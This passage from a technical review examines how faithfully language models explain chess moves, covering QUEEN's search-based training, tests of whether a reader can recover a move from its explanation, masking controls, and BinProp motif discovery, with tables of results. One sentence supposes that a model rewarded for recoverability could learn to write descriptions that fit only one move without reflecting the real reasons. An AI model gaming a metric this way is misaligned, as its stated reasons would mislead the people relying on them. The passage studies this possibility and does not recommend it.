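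The question training deals with the kind of grounding error that Lee and colleagues found, where a comment puts a piece on the wrong square. It is also essential for choosing moves. After the first round of training on explanations, the model avoided a mistake on the first move in 73.9% of puzzles. That figure fell to 1.3% without the question training, and to 9.7% when a written list of pieces replaced Leela's network.

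None of the listed questions is about an outpost, a pin or a weak king. The model learns which pieces attack a square, but these stages don't teach it the names of such patterns or when they matter.

### Explanations from three successor positions

Bhaskar and colleagues first trained the model on about 8,600 explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a general language model from OpenAI, after filtering out those that recommended illegal moves or mistakes. Each explanation contains a prose analysis, a best move, a critical line (the expected best play for both sides), up to four promising moves and an evaluation. The model learned the format but still often recommended bad or illegal moves.

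To improve it, the researchers borrowed the principle of minimax search and applied it to explanations as well as numbers. Each round works as follows:

1. Take about 400,000 positions from human games, puzzles and the model's own games against Stockfish.
2. Have the model name three promising moves in each position. If all three are poor, replace the worst with Stockfish's choice.
3. Play each of the three moves and have the model explain the resulting position.
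4. If one of these explanations recommends a mistake or has an evaluation far from Stockfish's, start again from that later position, up to five times.
5. Choose the move that leaves the opponent with the lowest evaluation.
6. Give the three explanations to a second language model, Qwen3.8-27B, and have it merge them into one explanation of the original position. It may not add any chess ideas of its own.
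7. Keep the merged explanation only if its line improves on the model's original one at the first move where they differ.
8. Train the model on the explanations that remain, usually about 250,000.

In the invented tree, the model would explain the positions after A and after B, both from Black's side. The explanation for A gives Black −0.9, and the one for B gives Black −0.2, with r as Black's best move. Code selects A because it leaves Black worse off. The merged text can then present A as best and B as weaker because of r.

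This is an advance on Lee and colleagues' control codes, which did not include r. The merged explanation is also contrastive by design, since the prompt includes the inferior moves along with an instruction to emphasize the best one more.

When it plays, the finished QUEEN writes a single explanation and names a move, without running this procedure. If it mentions the reply r, it has predicted what an analysis of the next position would contain, and there is no search record to confirm that r influenced its choice.

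### Playing strength and mistake-free lines

QUEEN's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over seven rounds, with intermediate estimates of 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434 and 2559. Bhaskar and colleagues anchored the ratings to the scale used on Lichess, where the median grandmaster has a blitz rating of 2730.

Each estimate comes from 32 games, four against each of eight engines, all starting from one of two openings. A rating based on so few games could easily be off by 100 points, so the apparent drop after the fifth round may be due to chance. The overall rise is far too large for chance to explain.

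The researchers also checked QUEEN's critical lines, using Stockfish to look for mistakes by either side:

| Model | Rating | Puzzles: sound first move | Puzzles: mistake-free line | Game positions: sound first move | Game positions: mistake-free line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 91.6% | 68.8% | 97.1% | 66.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 89.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 81.9% | 65.1% | 86.8% | 61.5% |
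| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 53.5% | 35.6% | 73.6% | 47.1% |

QUEEN is clearly better at choosing the first move, but its lead over Gemini in mistake-free lines for puzzles is only 1.9 percentage points, which could be chance. When the first move is sound, the rest of the line is sound 75% of the time for QUEEN, 81% for Gemini and 79% for Sol. QUEEN's rate may be lower because it finds good moves in some puzzles where the others fail, and those puzzles may have harder continuations. The models may also write lines of different lengths. Even so, about a third of QUEEN's lines contain a mistake, so the continuation it gives to support a good move is often unsound.

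### Explanations with doubtful concepts

Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rate explanations from 1 to 5, with Stockfish's three best lines as a reference. The ratings covered structural coherence (the moves and lines discussed) and conceptual coherence (ideas such as forks and outposts).

| Model | Structural coherence | Conceptual coherence | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 3.51 | 2.76 | 4.45 |
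| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.55 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.51 | 3.61 | 4.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.82 | 2.94 | 4.96 |
| C1 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 4.94 |

QUEEN matches Sol on lines but does much worse on concepts, scoring 2.76 against Sol's 3.61. On the judge's scale, a 3 means the analysis is generally right but contains serious false claims about patterns, and a 2 means most of the concepts are false. QUEEN also scores lower than Luna, which plays about 900 points worse.

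Sol rated its own explanations, so its score of 3.61 may be inflated. That bias is less likely to explain why Gemini also scored higher than QUEEN. The judge was told to ignore cases where QUEEN calls dark squares light, which can happen because Leela's network represents the board from the perspective of the side to move. This was lenient, because such errors could confuse a student. C1's structural score may be too low, because the judge was told to give particular weight to a final critical line, which C1 is not trained to provide.

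The researchers attribute QUEEN's low conceptual score to the training loop, which can teach the model better lines but not the meaning of motifs it has never learned to describe. The merging model is instructed to stay faithful to the explanations of successor positions and not to correct them, even if one wrongly mentions a fork. The later filters compare moves and evaluations, so a text with a better line and a false fork can pass into the next round of training.

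A printed example contains errors of this kind. QUEEN recommends moving White's queen to c2 and calls the immediate pawn advance to e4 inferior. Its explanation places a black knight on f8 and describes it as still on its starting square, but Black's knights start on b8 and g8. Its reason for rejecting the advance is better because it includes a specific reply, of the kind that r represents in the invented tree. Black exchanges pawns and moves a knight to g4, attacking White's bishop. However, QUEEN's recommended line ends with the same pawn advance and exchange, after which the knight move still seems to be available. The explanation gives no reason why the reply would be a problem in only one of the lines.

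### Whose reasons does QUEEN give?

Bhaskar and colleagues consider the possibility that QUEEN simply copies Leela's preferred move and then makes up an explanation. To test this, they chose 1,000 positions in which at least five moves had win rates within 3 percentage points of the best one:

| QUEEN's move | Share of positions |
|---|---|
| Leela's first choice | 46.2% |
| Another of Leela's top five | 39.1% |
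| Outside Leela's top five | 14.7% |

QUEEN chooses a different move from Leela in 53.8% of these positions. The researchers conclude that it uses the network's representations to make its own choice rather than simply reproducing Leela's.

The result rules out exact copying, but an imperfect copy would also differ often in these positions, because when five moves are nearly equal, a small error is enough to change which one comes first. A program that picked at random from five equally good moves would match Leela about 20% of the time if Leela's choice was among them. QUEEN's 46.2% match rate suggests that Leela's preferences still have considerable influence. The researchers give no baseline for the expected disagreement, such as how often two Leela networks of different strength disagree.

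Even if QUEEN's choice of move doesn't depend on Leela's ranking, the written explanation may not influence it either. QUEEN's connecting blocks and language layers might use Leela's activations to select a move before they produce the first sentence, and the explanation would then justify a decision QUEEN had already made. Disagreement with Leela is evidence about where the move came from, but it doesn't show whether the written reasons affected it.

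The order of the text makes this a serious possibility. A language model writes from left to right, so later sentences can't affect earlier ones. In the printed example, QUEEN describes the position in general terms, names the queen move as best, and only then discusses e4 and a quiet pawn move, a3. The written case against e4 therefore can't have led QUEEN to name the queen move, although the network may have made a similar comparison internally. The separate field for the best move comes last, but it only has to repeat the move already given in the prose.

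For the merged training texts, code compares the three evaluations and picks the best move. The prompt then tells Qwen to treat this move as mandatory and not to override the numbers, even if the prose sounds more favourable to another move. QUEEN thus learns from explanations written after the decision, much as C1 does, although QUEEN's texts draw on an analysis of the alternatives.

The researchers also trained a version whose first explanations came from templates instead of GPT-5.6 Sol. A search guided by Stockfish's neural network picked the lines, and the templates described up to three of the largest changes in hand-written features such as mobility and king safety. The words and the choice of moves came from different evaluations, as they did for some of the comments in Guid's program. This version began at 2115 and reached 2497 after three rounds, compared with 1782 and 2346 for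 QUEEN at the same stages. Bhaskar and colleagues take this as a sign that a frontier model isn't necessary for learning good explanations, but they report only playing strength for this version. The two versions differed in both lines and wording, so the comparison can't show which made the difference. It does show that a model can become a strong player even if the reasons given in its first training texts did not determine the moves.

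A more direct test would be to have QUEEN name a move without writing any analysis first. If it nearly always named the same move as it does after writing analysis, the analysis would have little effect on the choice. Researchers could also alter the analysis that precedes the move, for example by removing a threat, and check whether the recommendation changed. The appendices of *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* compare ways of connecting the two networks and give the training settings, sample explanations and prompts, but they report neither test.

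## Testing whether a reader can recover the move from the explanation

Some tests need only the finished text and a reader, unlike those suggested for QUEEN, which require control over the model that writes the explanation. If the text gives the reason for a move, someone who reads it should find the move more often than someone who sees only the position. The reader should also handle the opponent's replies better, because a reason usually applies to more than one position. Researchers who study language models call a system simulatable if an observer can predict its outputs, and they judge an explanation by how much it improves those predictions.

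*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) reports an early version of this test in chess, using highlighted pieces instead of text. The program removes each piece in turn, measures how much this changes Stockfish's preference for its chosen move, and highlights the pieces that matter most. Forty players rated 1600 to 2000 tried 15 puzzles, with or without highlights. They solved 56.67% of the plain puzzles, 72.41% of those with the new highlights, and 40.84% and 24.60% of those with highlights from two older methods. The researchers describe the method that scored 24.60% as marginally better than no highlights, which contradicts their table. Only the comparison with plain puzzles shows that the older methods misled the players.

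Two studies from 2026 apply the idea to text. One tests descriptions of Stockfish's play, and the other tests a language model's explanations of its own moves.

### Describing a pruned engine tree

Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, want descriptions that help people play better. They define a strategy as a rule that gives a move for every position in which it is the player's turn. A full strategy is far too large to describe, so they work with puzzles of a fixed length and prune the tree:

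1. At the solver's turns, keep only Stockfish's best move.
2. At the opponent's turns, keep the three replies that Stockfish ranks highest.
3. Give the tree to a language model and ask for a short description that another player can follow.

A three-ply puzzle leaves a tree of seven moves: the solver's first move, three replies, and an answer to each. The description grows more slowly than the tree. In one puzzle, keeping five replies instead of one increased the tree from 3 moves to 11 but only about doubled the length of the description.

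This pruning limits what the description can explain. In the invented tree, White chooses A because Black can answer B with r. Since B is not the best move, the pruned tree would omit B and r and keep only A, Black's replies to it and White's answers. The language model's input would therefore show what to play after A but not why A is better than B.

### The worst-reply test

A player can follow the main line perfectly and still lose to a different reply. Cui and colleagues give an example from noughts and crosses, a rule that draws when the opponent starts in the centre but can lose when the opponent starts in a corner. Their test therefore looks for the reply that the solver handles worst:

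1. The solver reads the position and the description, and plays a move.
2. Stockfish supplies the opponent's three best replies.
3. The solver answers each reply, and Stockfish evaluates the three resulting positions.
4. The test continues from the position that is worst for the solver, and repeats steps 2 to 4 until the puzzle ends.

The score is the solver's winning chance in the final position, from 0 to 1, calculated with the Lichess formula. Suppose a solver's answers to the three replies lead to winning chances of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.30. The worst-reply test gives a score of 0.30, while a test of only the main line would give 0.90.

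The score is an upper bound on the solver's true worst case, because a fourth reply might be harder to handle. As long as the solver plays Stockfish's moves, the opponent's three replies should be the same ones that were in the tree given to the language model. The results therefore don't show how well a description prepares the solver for a reply that the description omits.

### Scores for two language models

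Cui and colleagues used 100 Lichess puzzles and two language models from OpenAI as solvers: o3, in a version from April 2025, and the weaker gpt-oss-120b. In this table o3 wrote all the descriptions:

| What the solver receives besides the position | o3 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| List of concepts | 0.611 | 0.320 |
| Description written from concepts | 0.648 | 0.475 |
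| Description written from the tree | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| The same description after up to three revisions | 0.851 | 0.654 |
| The raw tree | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| Stockfish plays instead | 0.877 | 0.877 |

The description from the tree raised o3's score by 0.191, about three quarters of the 0.255 that perfect play would have added. The description from concepts raised it by 0.026, less than the usual variation between runs.

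The concepts were the theme labels that Lichess attaches to its puzzles, such as "fork". Cui and colleagues chose these labels to separate the value of concepts from the difficulty of identifying them, which concept-guided commentary also has to do. The labels were mostly right, but a solver who knows that a position contains a fork still has to find the fork.

The weaker solver gained much more from the description written from concepts, and its score rose from 0.195 to 0.475. Cui and colleagues attribute part of this gain to o3's own chess knowledge, because o3 often suggested specific moves that it had worked out itself. Some of its suggestions were bad. In one example, Black is in check and the only legal capture is to take the checking rook with the king, but both o3 and gpt-oss-120b, when given only the concepts, wrote that Black should capture with the queen.

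A solver's score depends on the strength of both the writer and the reader. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend treating the score as a measure of how useful a description is to a particular class of players.

### Thirty students

The researchers repeated the test with 30 university students and 30 puzzles from a children's book on chess tactics. Each student solved ten puzzles without help, ten with the book's solution and ten with a description o3 had written from the tree. The condition for each puzzle varied between students, so that no condition got all the easy puzzles.

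The test was slightly different from the original. Students chose a move in every position that could arise if they played correctly, and the researchers traced the worst branch afterwards. If a student's move on that branch was not Stockfish's choice, scoring stopped there, because nobody could ask the student how the game would have continued. Cui and colleagues applied the same rule to o3:

| Description | Students, main line | Students, three replies | o3, main line | o3, three replies |
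|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 | 0.437 | 0.480 | 0.387 |
| From the book | 0.573 | 0.531 | 0.646 | 0.588 |
| Written by o3 | 0.604 | 0.513 | 0.722 | 0.619 |
| Best possible | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.722 |

Both kinds of text helped the students. They scored 0.031 higher on the main line with o3's descriptions than with the book's, and 0.018 higher across three replies with the book's. Cui and colleagues conclude that o3 conveys the main line well but may be worse than human writers at conveying the variations. That is possible, but with 30 students and a standard deviation of about 0.13 in each condition, both differences could easily be due to chance.

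The book's advantage, if real, is surprising because o3 usually listed an answer to each of the three replies and the book often didn't. In one puzzle, White can capture a knight on d5 with the queen. The book explains that this is a temporary sacrifice, because if Black takes the queen, a knight check forks the king and queen and wins the queen back. It covers no other reply. o3's description gives the same line and answers two other replies, but calls the knight on d5 a pawn. One of the students noticed such errors, and Cui and colleagues warn that they can lead a reader to the wrong move. A student who understands why the sacrifice works may also be able to handle replies the book leaves out.

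o3's results did not predict the students' results well. Across three replies, o3 did better with its own descriptions than with the book's, while the students did slightly worse with o3's. On the main line, o3 made no mistakes with its own descriptions, but the students still fell well short of a perfect score. A researcher who used only o3 as a reader would overestimate how much its descriptions help people.

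### Explanations that name the move

A more basic problem with these scores is that the descriptions name the moves, so a solver can follow them without understanding the reasons. A typical description begins with the solver's first move in chess notation and continues with "if White replies…, answer…". The model o3 did as well with the raw tree, which contains no reasons, as with the best description. The test can't distinguish an explanation from an instruction, because it measures how well a text transmits a set of moves, which is what Cui and colleagues mean by "faithful".

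Jhamtani and colleagues' 2018 study already had this problem, since annotators inferred the move most often from the template comments, which simply stated it.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, describe two ways in which a reader can succeed without learning anything from the reasons. The reader may be able to predict the answer from the question alone, or the explanation may simply restate the answer. To correct for the former, they subtract the reader's accuracy without the explanation. To correct for the latter, they check whether the reader can name the answer from the explanation alone, with the question hidden. They divide the examples into a group where this is possible and a group where it isn't, and average the two gains:

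$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{\text{leak}} + \Delta_{\text{no leak}}\right)$$

Each *Δ* is the reader's accuracy with the question and the explanation, minus the accuracy with the question alone.

Suppose 80 of 100 chess explanations reveal the move. The reader's accuracy rises from 30% to 95% on those 80 and from 30% to 40% on the other 20. The average gain across all 100 is 54 percentage points, but the adjusted score, which weights the two groups equally, is (65 + 10) / 2 = 37.5. The 10-point gain in the smaller group is the best evidence that the reasons helped, because those explanations don't reveal the move.

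Hase and colleagues don't consider leakage a fault. In their two sets of language tasks, about 85% and 97% of human-written explanations gave the answer away. Chess teachers normally name the move too. The adjustment is meant to keep an explanation's reasons from getting credit when the reader recovered the move only because the explanation named it.

Language models used as readers can often guess the answer without an explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the output of text classifiers. On several datasets, the models predicted more than 70% of the outputs correctly from only the task and the category names. Explanations added little. When the researchers replaced the category names with neutral labels, the most successful explanation simply stated which name belonged to which label. They recommend including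 a trivial explanation like this as a baseline and using several different readers. In Cui and colleagues' study, the raw tree serves as such a baseline, and no description beat it with o3 as the solver.

### Showing everyone the move

One way to deal with leakage is to give the move to every reader and check whether the text adds anything. Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, did this in a study of learning. Their program picked the most important terms from Stockfish's hand-written evaluation, such as mobility and passed pawns, and turned them into sentences. Sixty players practised endgames on three consecutive days in one of four groups:

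- no help;
- the best move, highlighted on the board;
- the highlighted move and a rationale from Stockfish's terms;
- the highlighted move and a rationale that could also mention captures, checks and checkmates.

The players also played six games each day without help, and the researchers compared those results. Only the last group did significantly better than the players who had practised without help. It also won significantly more often than the group that saw only the highlighted move, although the quality of its individual moves was not significantly better. Both groups had seen the best moves, so players seem to have learned something from the text that they did not learn from the moves alone.

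However, the captures, checks and checkmates came from rules the researchers had added, because Stockfish's evaluation function had no terms for them. The rationales drawn only from Stockfish's terms brought no significant improvement. The two rationale groups also did not differ significantly from each other, but with about 15 players per group, the study could have missed a moderate effect. If the added rules did make the difference, the most useful sentences did not come from the evaluation function.

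### Masking the move

Another way to deal with leakage is to delete the move from the text. Parfenova calls the result move recoverability. Given *n* explanations with the move mentions removed,

$$\text{recoverability} = \frac{\text{number of moves the reader infers correctly}}{n}$$

The language model GPT-4.1-mini chose a move in each of 200 Lichess endgame puzzles and wrote three versions of its explanation: a brief one, a calculation and a lesson. A program then removed the move and other chess notation from the text, and a language model tried to infer the move from the position and the remaining text.

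The test has two possible targets, the move that GPT-4.1-mini chose and the puzzle's actual solution. The ranges cover the three styles:

| Reader | GPT-4.1-mini's own move | The solution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 38 to 40% | 6 to 9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 to 8% | 1 to 3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 to 10% | 1 to 2% |

The explanations point to the model's own move far more often than to the right one, mainly because GPT-4.1-mini plays badly. An explanation of a wrong move should not lead the reader to the right one, and the model found the solution in only 7 to 10% of the puzzles. Only 42 to 59% of its answers were legal moves.

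GPT-4.1-mini recovered 38 to 40% of the moves as a reader, but it had also chosen those moves and written the explanations. It might have named the same moves if it had seen only the positions again, and Parfenova does not report that control for GPT-4.1-mini. The other two readers recovered far fewer moves from the same explanations, so the recovery rate must depend on more than the text.

GPT-4.1-mini recovered its move about equally often from the calculations, which averaged 146 words, and from the brief explanations, which averaged 44.

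### Controls for masked explanations

Parfenova ran the missing controls with the other two readers on 50 of the puzzles. With three styles per puzzle, each percentage covers about 150 answers:

| What the reader receives | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Explanation only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Position and explanation without chess notation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and explanation with stricter masking | 7.3% | 2.7% |
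| Position and an explanation from another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Position and full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

Llama and Qwen recover the move almost entirely from the notation in the explanation. When the notation is removed, the explanation increases Llama's correct answers from 7 to 11 and Qwen's from 1 to 3. Parfenova finds that neither gain is clearly different from zero.

Both readers also often failed to return a readable move. Given only the position, Llama failed about half the time and Qwen 62% of the time, and these failures count as wrong answers. When Parfenova repeated the analysis using only readable answers, Llama recovered 9% of the moves from the position alone and 17% with the masked explanation, still far below the 78% it recovered from the full text.

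It is hard to decide how much to mask. An audit of 60 explanations found that more than half still contained clues after the ordinary masking, such as a mention of promotion, which in an endgame may be possible for only one pawn. The stricter masking removes squares, promotion and phrases that describe a move directly. But the reasons for a chess move often involve particular squares. In the sentence "the king has to reach d6 before Black's king does", the square is both a clue to the move and part of the reason for it. If the program deletes the square and the reader then fails to find the move, we learn nothing about the original explanation.

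Parfenova also measured whether explanations shifted a reader's preferences among moves even when its answer stayed the same. The reader, the language model Qwen2.5-32B, gave a probability to every legal move in the 50 puzzles. In the test of brief explanations, it ranked the solution among its top three moves in 42% of the puzzles when it saw only the position. Adding a brief explanation from a different puzzle lowered this to 26%. In the test of calculations, adding one from a different puzzle lowered the share from 40% to 22%. The text therefore affects the reader, and a plausible explanation of the wrong position can make it play worse.

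With stricter masking, the model's own explanation moved GPT-4.1-mini's choice into the top three in a further 4 to 12% of the puzzles, depending on the style, but did not reliably improve the rank of the solution. In pawn endings, GPT-4.1-mini recovered its own move from 55% of the explanations that mentioned an expected idea, such as promotion or king activity, and from 26% of those that didn't. The shares of correct moves in the two groups were 14% and 11%. Mentioning these ideas may help a reader guess the intended plan whether or not the plan works.

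All these moves came from a language model, so the results don't show how well anyone can explain an engine's choice. Researchers could use the same method on explanations of Stockfish's moves. A high score would show that the text distinguishes Stockfish's move from others, but the test wouldn't check the text against Stockfish's search.

### Recovery without faithfulness

Parfenova describes recoverability as a behavioural proxy for faithfulness, not as direct evidence of how the model made its decision. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses similar prediction tests to measure how useful explanations are. Interpreting recoverability as a measure of usefulness is more cautious, because a reader can recover the right move from a false reason.

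Both chess studies contain explanations that would lead a reader to the right first move but are wrong about the position. In the puzzle where Black's king has to capture a rook on d6, o3's description from the tree recommends the capture but calls the rook a knight. After several revisions, gpt-oss-120b also recommended the capture, but added that Black's position was already lost, whereas the descriptions o3 wrote from the same tree have Black coming out well ahead in material. Parfenova prints GPT-4.1-mini's explanation of h4, the correct pawn move in a position from a book of endgame studies. The explanation presents h4 as the start of a winning plan, but White can at best draw.

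A true reason can have the same defect. Suppose A is the only move in the invented tree that keeps both of White's bishops. The sentence "White should keep both bishops" then identifies A without naming it and would pass even strict masking, although A was chosen because of r.

An explainer that knows the chosen move but nothing about the engine's search can still achieve high recoverability by writing a description that fits no other move. A language model rewarded for recoverability could learn to write such descriptions.

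A text that only hints at one answer helps less when the reader has to predict several decisions. Cui and colleagues' test partly requires this by asking for answers to different replies, although their descriptions usually list the answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) goes further, outside chess. A reader sees a language model's answer and explanation, then predicts its answer to a related question with different details. The explanations improved these predictions for every model tested.

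### Faithfulness without recovery

A reader may also fail to find the move from a faithful explanation, most simply because the reader plays badly. Cui and colleagues divided the 25 students who reported a rating into three groups. With the book's solutions, the lowest-rated group scored 0.494 across three replies, still below the 0.553 that the highest-rated group scored without any help. Similarly, o3 plays xiangqi (Chinese chess) badly, and it scored only 0.453 out of a possible 0.651 even when given a tree of the engine's moves, which faithfully recorded the engine's strategy. In ordinary chess, the same kind of tree had brought o3 close to perfect play.

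If a reader is strong enough to find the move from the position alone, even a faithful explanation can't raise the score. The test works best with readers who are strong enough to use a reason but not to discover it themselves, and that range of strength varies with the position.

Even a reader of the right strength may not recover the move, because a reason for rejecting one move doesn't always identify the best one. "B allows r" is the faithful explanation of why White prefers A to B. A reader already choosing between the two can infer A from it, but in a position with 30 legal moves it rules out only one. Masking would make recovery harder, since it would remove both B and r and leave only the word "allows".

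## Testing whether the stated ideas separate good positions from bad ones

Recoverability depends on who reads the explanation, and a text can score well merely by indicating the move. Press and Golubev devised a test that needs no reader. If the rationale for a move is that it exposes the opponent's king, the king should be exposed in the good positions that follow the move and not in the worse positions that follow an alternative. So that a program can check this, each motif in their test is a short Python function that takes a position and returns True or False.

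### Three groups of positions

The test uses 100 positions from master games. In each one, Stockfish scores the best move between +75 and +125 centipawns. It scores an alternative at least 75 centipawns lower and no higher than +50. The difference between the two moves may not be visible on the board for some time, so Stockfish plays on after each move for at least six plies, until it reaches a quiet position with no check and no obvious capture to come. The program then branches into several plausible lines and collects three groups of quiet positions:

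- **Positives** follow the best move and keep the advantage.
- **Negatives** follow the alternative and lack the advantage.
- **Nearby negatives** follow the best move and a good continuation until the same player makes a weaker move near the end and loses the advantage. They differ from a sound line only in the last two plies.

A language model receives four positive and four negative positions and has to find motifs that are true of the positive ones and false of the negative ones. The program then runs each motif on 24 other positions, eight from each of three groups. The motif's generalization score is its lowest accuracy on any of the three groups.

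The nearby negatives are there to catch accidental differences. In one of Press and Golubev's examples, Black's best move is a pawn capture on d4 and the alternative is a queen capture on b5. The motif "Black has a pawn on d6" separates the positions after the two moves but says little about why Black is better. With invented counts, its score might look like this:

| Group | Motif returns True | Correct answer | Accuracy |
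|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 8 of 8 | True | 100% |
| Negatives | 1 of 8 | False | 87.5% |
| Nearby negatives | 7 of 8 | False | 12.5% |

The average accuracy is 67%, but the score is 12.5%. The pawn usually stays on d6 after Black makes a mistake that loses the advantage, so the advantage can't consist of having that pawn. By contrast, GPT-5.5 proposed a motif that is true when White has a bishop far up the board aimed at one of the squares around Black's king. This motif scored 87.5%, so it was right on at least seven of the eight positions in every group.

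### How BinProp discovers motifs

Language models asked directly for motifs mostly produced overly specific ones, like the pawn on d6. One motif from Anthropic's Fable 5 checked whether White's queen was on d1 and Black's was on a5. Press and Golubev therefore built BinProp, which first collects general motifs and then applies them to a particular move.

The collection stage uses 200,000 positions from strong players' online games. Stockfish scores half of them between +125 and +250 centipawns for the player to move (the winning set) and half between −250 and −125 (the losing set). The language model proposes one motif at a time, for 100 steps, and a program measures how well it separates the two sets:

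$$\Delta(f) = P(f \text{ true} \mid \text{winning}) - P(f \text{ true} \mid \text{losing})$$

"The player to move is ahead in material" is true of 61.5% of winning positions and 5.5% of losing ones, so its Δ is 56 percentage points. BinProp discards any motif with a Δ of one point or less.

BinProp also discards near-duplicates. If an existing motif *g* is true in more than 70% of the winning positions where a new motif *f* is true, BinProp replaces *g* with *f* if *f* has the higher Δ and rejects *f* otherwise. In one run, the model proposed a motif for certain surpluses of pieces over pawns. It was true in 10,870 winning positions, but an existing motif, that the player to move is ahead in material, was true in all of them too. The new motif's Δ was lower, at 9.7, so BinProp rejected it. The model receives this feedback, with sample positions, before its next proposal.

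The loop produced 192 motifs across eight language models. To explain a move, BinProp runs the motifs from one model on the four positives and four negatives. A motif's fit is the share of positives on which it is true or the share of negatives on which it is false, whichever is lower. BinProp keeps motifs with a fit of at least 50%, ranks them by Δ times fit, and returns the top three. For example, a motif with a Δ of 16 and a fit of 75% scores 12, so it ranks above one with a Δ of 10 and a fit of 100%, which scores 10.

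### Scores in chess and three other games

BinProp raised the average chess score of all eight models:

| Model | Direct prompting | BinProp |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% |
| Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5% | 25.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.1% | 23.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.9% | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 10.2% | 17.4% |

Seven of the eight gains are clear, but the gain for DeepSeek could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 8.8 points.

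Press and Golubev also applied the method to Go, draughts and shogi, with a different engine for each game. These are averages over the eight models:

| Game | Direct prompting | BinProp | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 8% | 24% | 8 |
| Go | 15% | 28% | 8 |
| Draughts | 35% | 44% | 7 |
| Shogi | 24% | 31% | 8 |

The exception is Fable 5, the best model in chess and Go, which fell from 35.5% to 24.1% in draughts. One Go motif estimates territory from the density of nearby stones, and another compares how many stones each side has in groups with only one or two liberties.

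Two earlier methods did badly in chess when Fable 5 used them and another step turned their text into code. Concept-guided commentary scored 5.1%, and descriptions written from an engine tree, as in Cui and colleagues' study, scored 2.4%. The second score is weak evidence against those descriptions, which had helped language models and students play well. They list moves to play rather than properties that a later position can have or lack.

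### How good is a score of 30%?

It is difficult to say whether the motifs separate good positions from bad ones, because a meaningless motif can score higher. Suppose a function scrambles the position into a number and returns True if the number is even. It is right about half the time in each group, and the lowest of three such accuracies averages about 35%. That is higher than any model's score in chess, and Press and Golubev give no such baseline. Real motifs score lower on average because they return similar answers for similar boards, so they often get nearly a whole group wrong and score close to zero. High scores for single motifs are more convincing, because a meaningless function would reach 87.5% only about once in 23,000 tries.

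The same arithmetic applies to their selection oracle, which uses the hidden answers to pick the best motif for each position. Picking from one model's three motifs raises the average for BinProp from 23.5% to 35.6%, and picking from all eight models' motifs raises it to 66.0%. The best of 24 meaningless functions would average about 60%, so the 66.0% is weak evidence for Press and Golubev's suggestion that better selection or better motifs could improve the results, though they may be right.

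The BinProp experiments also raise doubts about which parts of the method matter. In short runs of the discovery loop, three of the four strongest models did better when they proposed each motif without seeing earlier proposals or feedback. Repeated runs with another set of four models, only one of them from the first group, mostly favoured the full loop. Ranking by Δ times fit was no better than picking at random among motifs that passed the 50% check. But Qwen3.5 fell from 17.8% to 1.6% when motifs were ranked by Δ alone, without the check. Most of the benefit thus seems to come from having a stock of general ideas and checking which ones apply to a given set of positions.

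### What the score misses

The test undervalues explanations about material. The last two plies before a nearby negative never include a capture or promotion, so the material there is the same as in the sound line it branches from. In the invented tree, if B loses a pawn to r, the motif "White is not a pawn down" is true after A and false after B and r. (The gap between A and B is 5 centipawns too small for the real test set, but the principle is the same.) The motif is also true of nearby negatives, where White plays A, keeps the pawn and later spoils the position with a quiet move. It would therefore score about zero, even though the lost pawn is why A is better than B.

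A motif has to describe what having the advantage generally looks like, which is a different task from stating what one move gained over another. This may be why Fable 5's test score rose by 18.7 points when it added a motif for positional advantages in positions with equal material.

Complicated motifs also have an advantage. In the two best chess runs, 76% of the motifs combined at least two chess concepts, compared with 32% in the two worst. One of Fable 5's motifs can be true because of a profitable capture, a weak enemy pawn, an advanced passed pawn or an attack on the king. In the extreme case, a function that returned True whenever Stockfish scored the position at +75 or more would get 100% without explaining anything. The rules forbid motifs from calling an engine, but a function with enough conditions starts to resemble an evaluation function.

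The reader sees only the conditions that applied to the position. A script records which part of the code returned True and the facts it used, for example that White's bishop on d3 attacks g6 and h7, and GPT-5.6 Sol turns them into readable text. The script then checks the piece locations and material counts again, so those details should be correct. But the score is for the whole function, and nobody has tested whether the part mentioned in the text would separate good positions from bad ones by itself.

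### Agreement with Stockfish and with masters

In one of two checks on whether higher-scoring motifs contain better chess knowledge, Press and Golubev drew many sets of ten motifs and turned each set into a small evaluation function, with one weight per motif fitted to Stockfish's scores. They counted how often each function rated the continuation of Stockfish's best move above that of a weaker move. Functions built from sets with higher generalization scores did so more often, with a correlation of 0.66. This makes it less likely that the generalization score is arbitrary, but the check is not independent because both measures rely on Stockfish's evaluations.

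They also asked 15 titled players to compare explanations. Each question showed two positions and two explanations from the same model, one from direct prompting and one from BinProp, without naming the method. The players chose BinProp's explanation in 59.9% of 232 answers, but the 95% interval (48.5% to 70.9%) includes 50%, so the study doesn't establish that titled players prefer BinProp. On questions where everyone agreed, the share was 74.6%, with an even wider interval (48.4% to 94.7%). Two players who judged the same question agreed only 63% of the time, which suggests that many of the choices were close or that neither explanation was good.

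### Move 37

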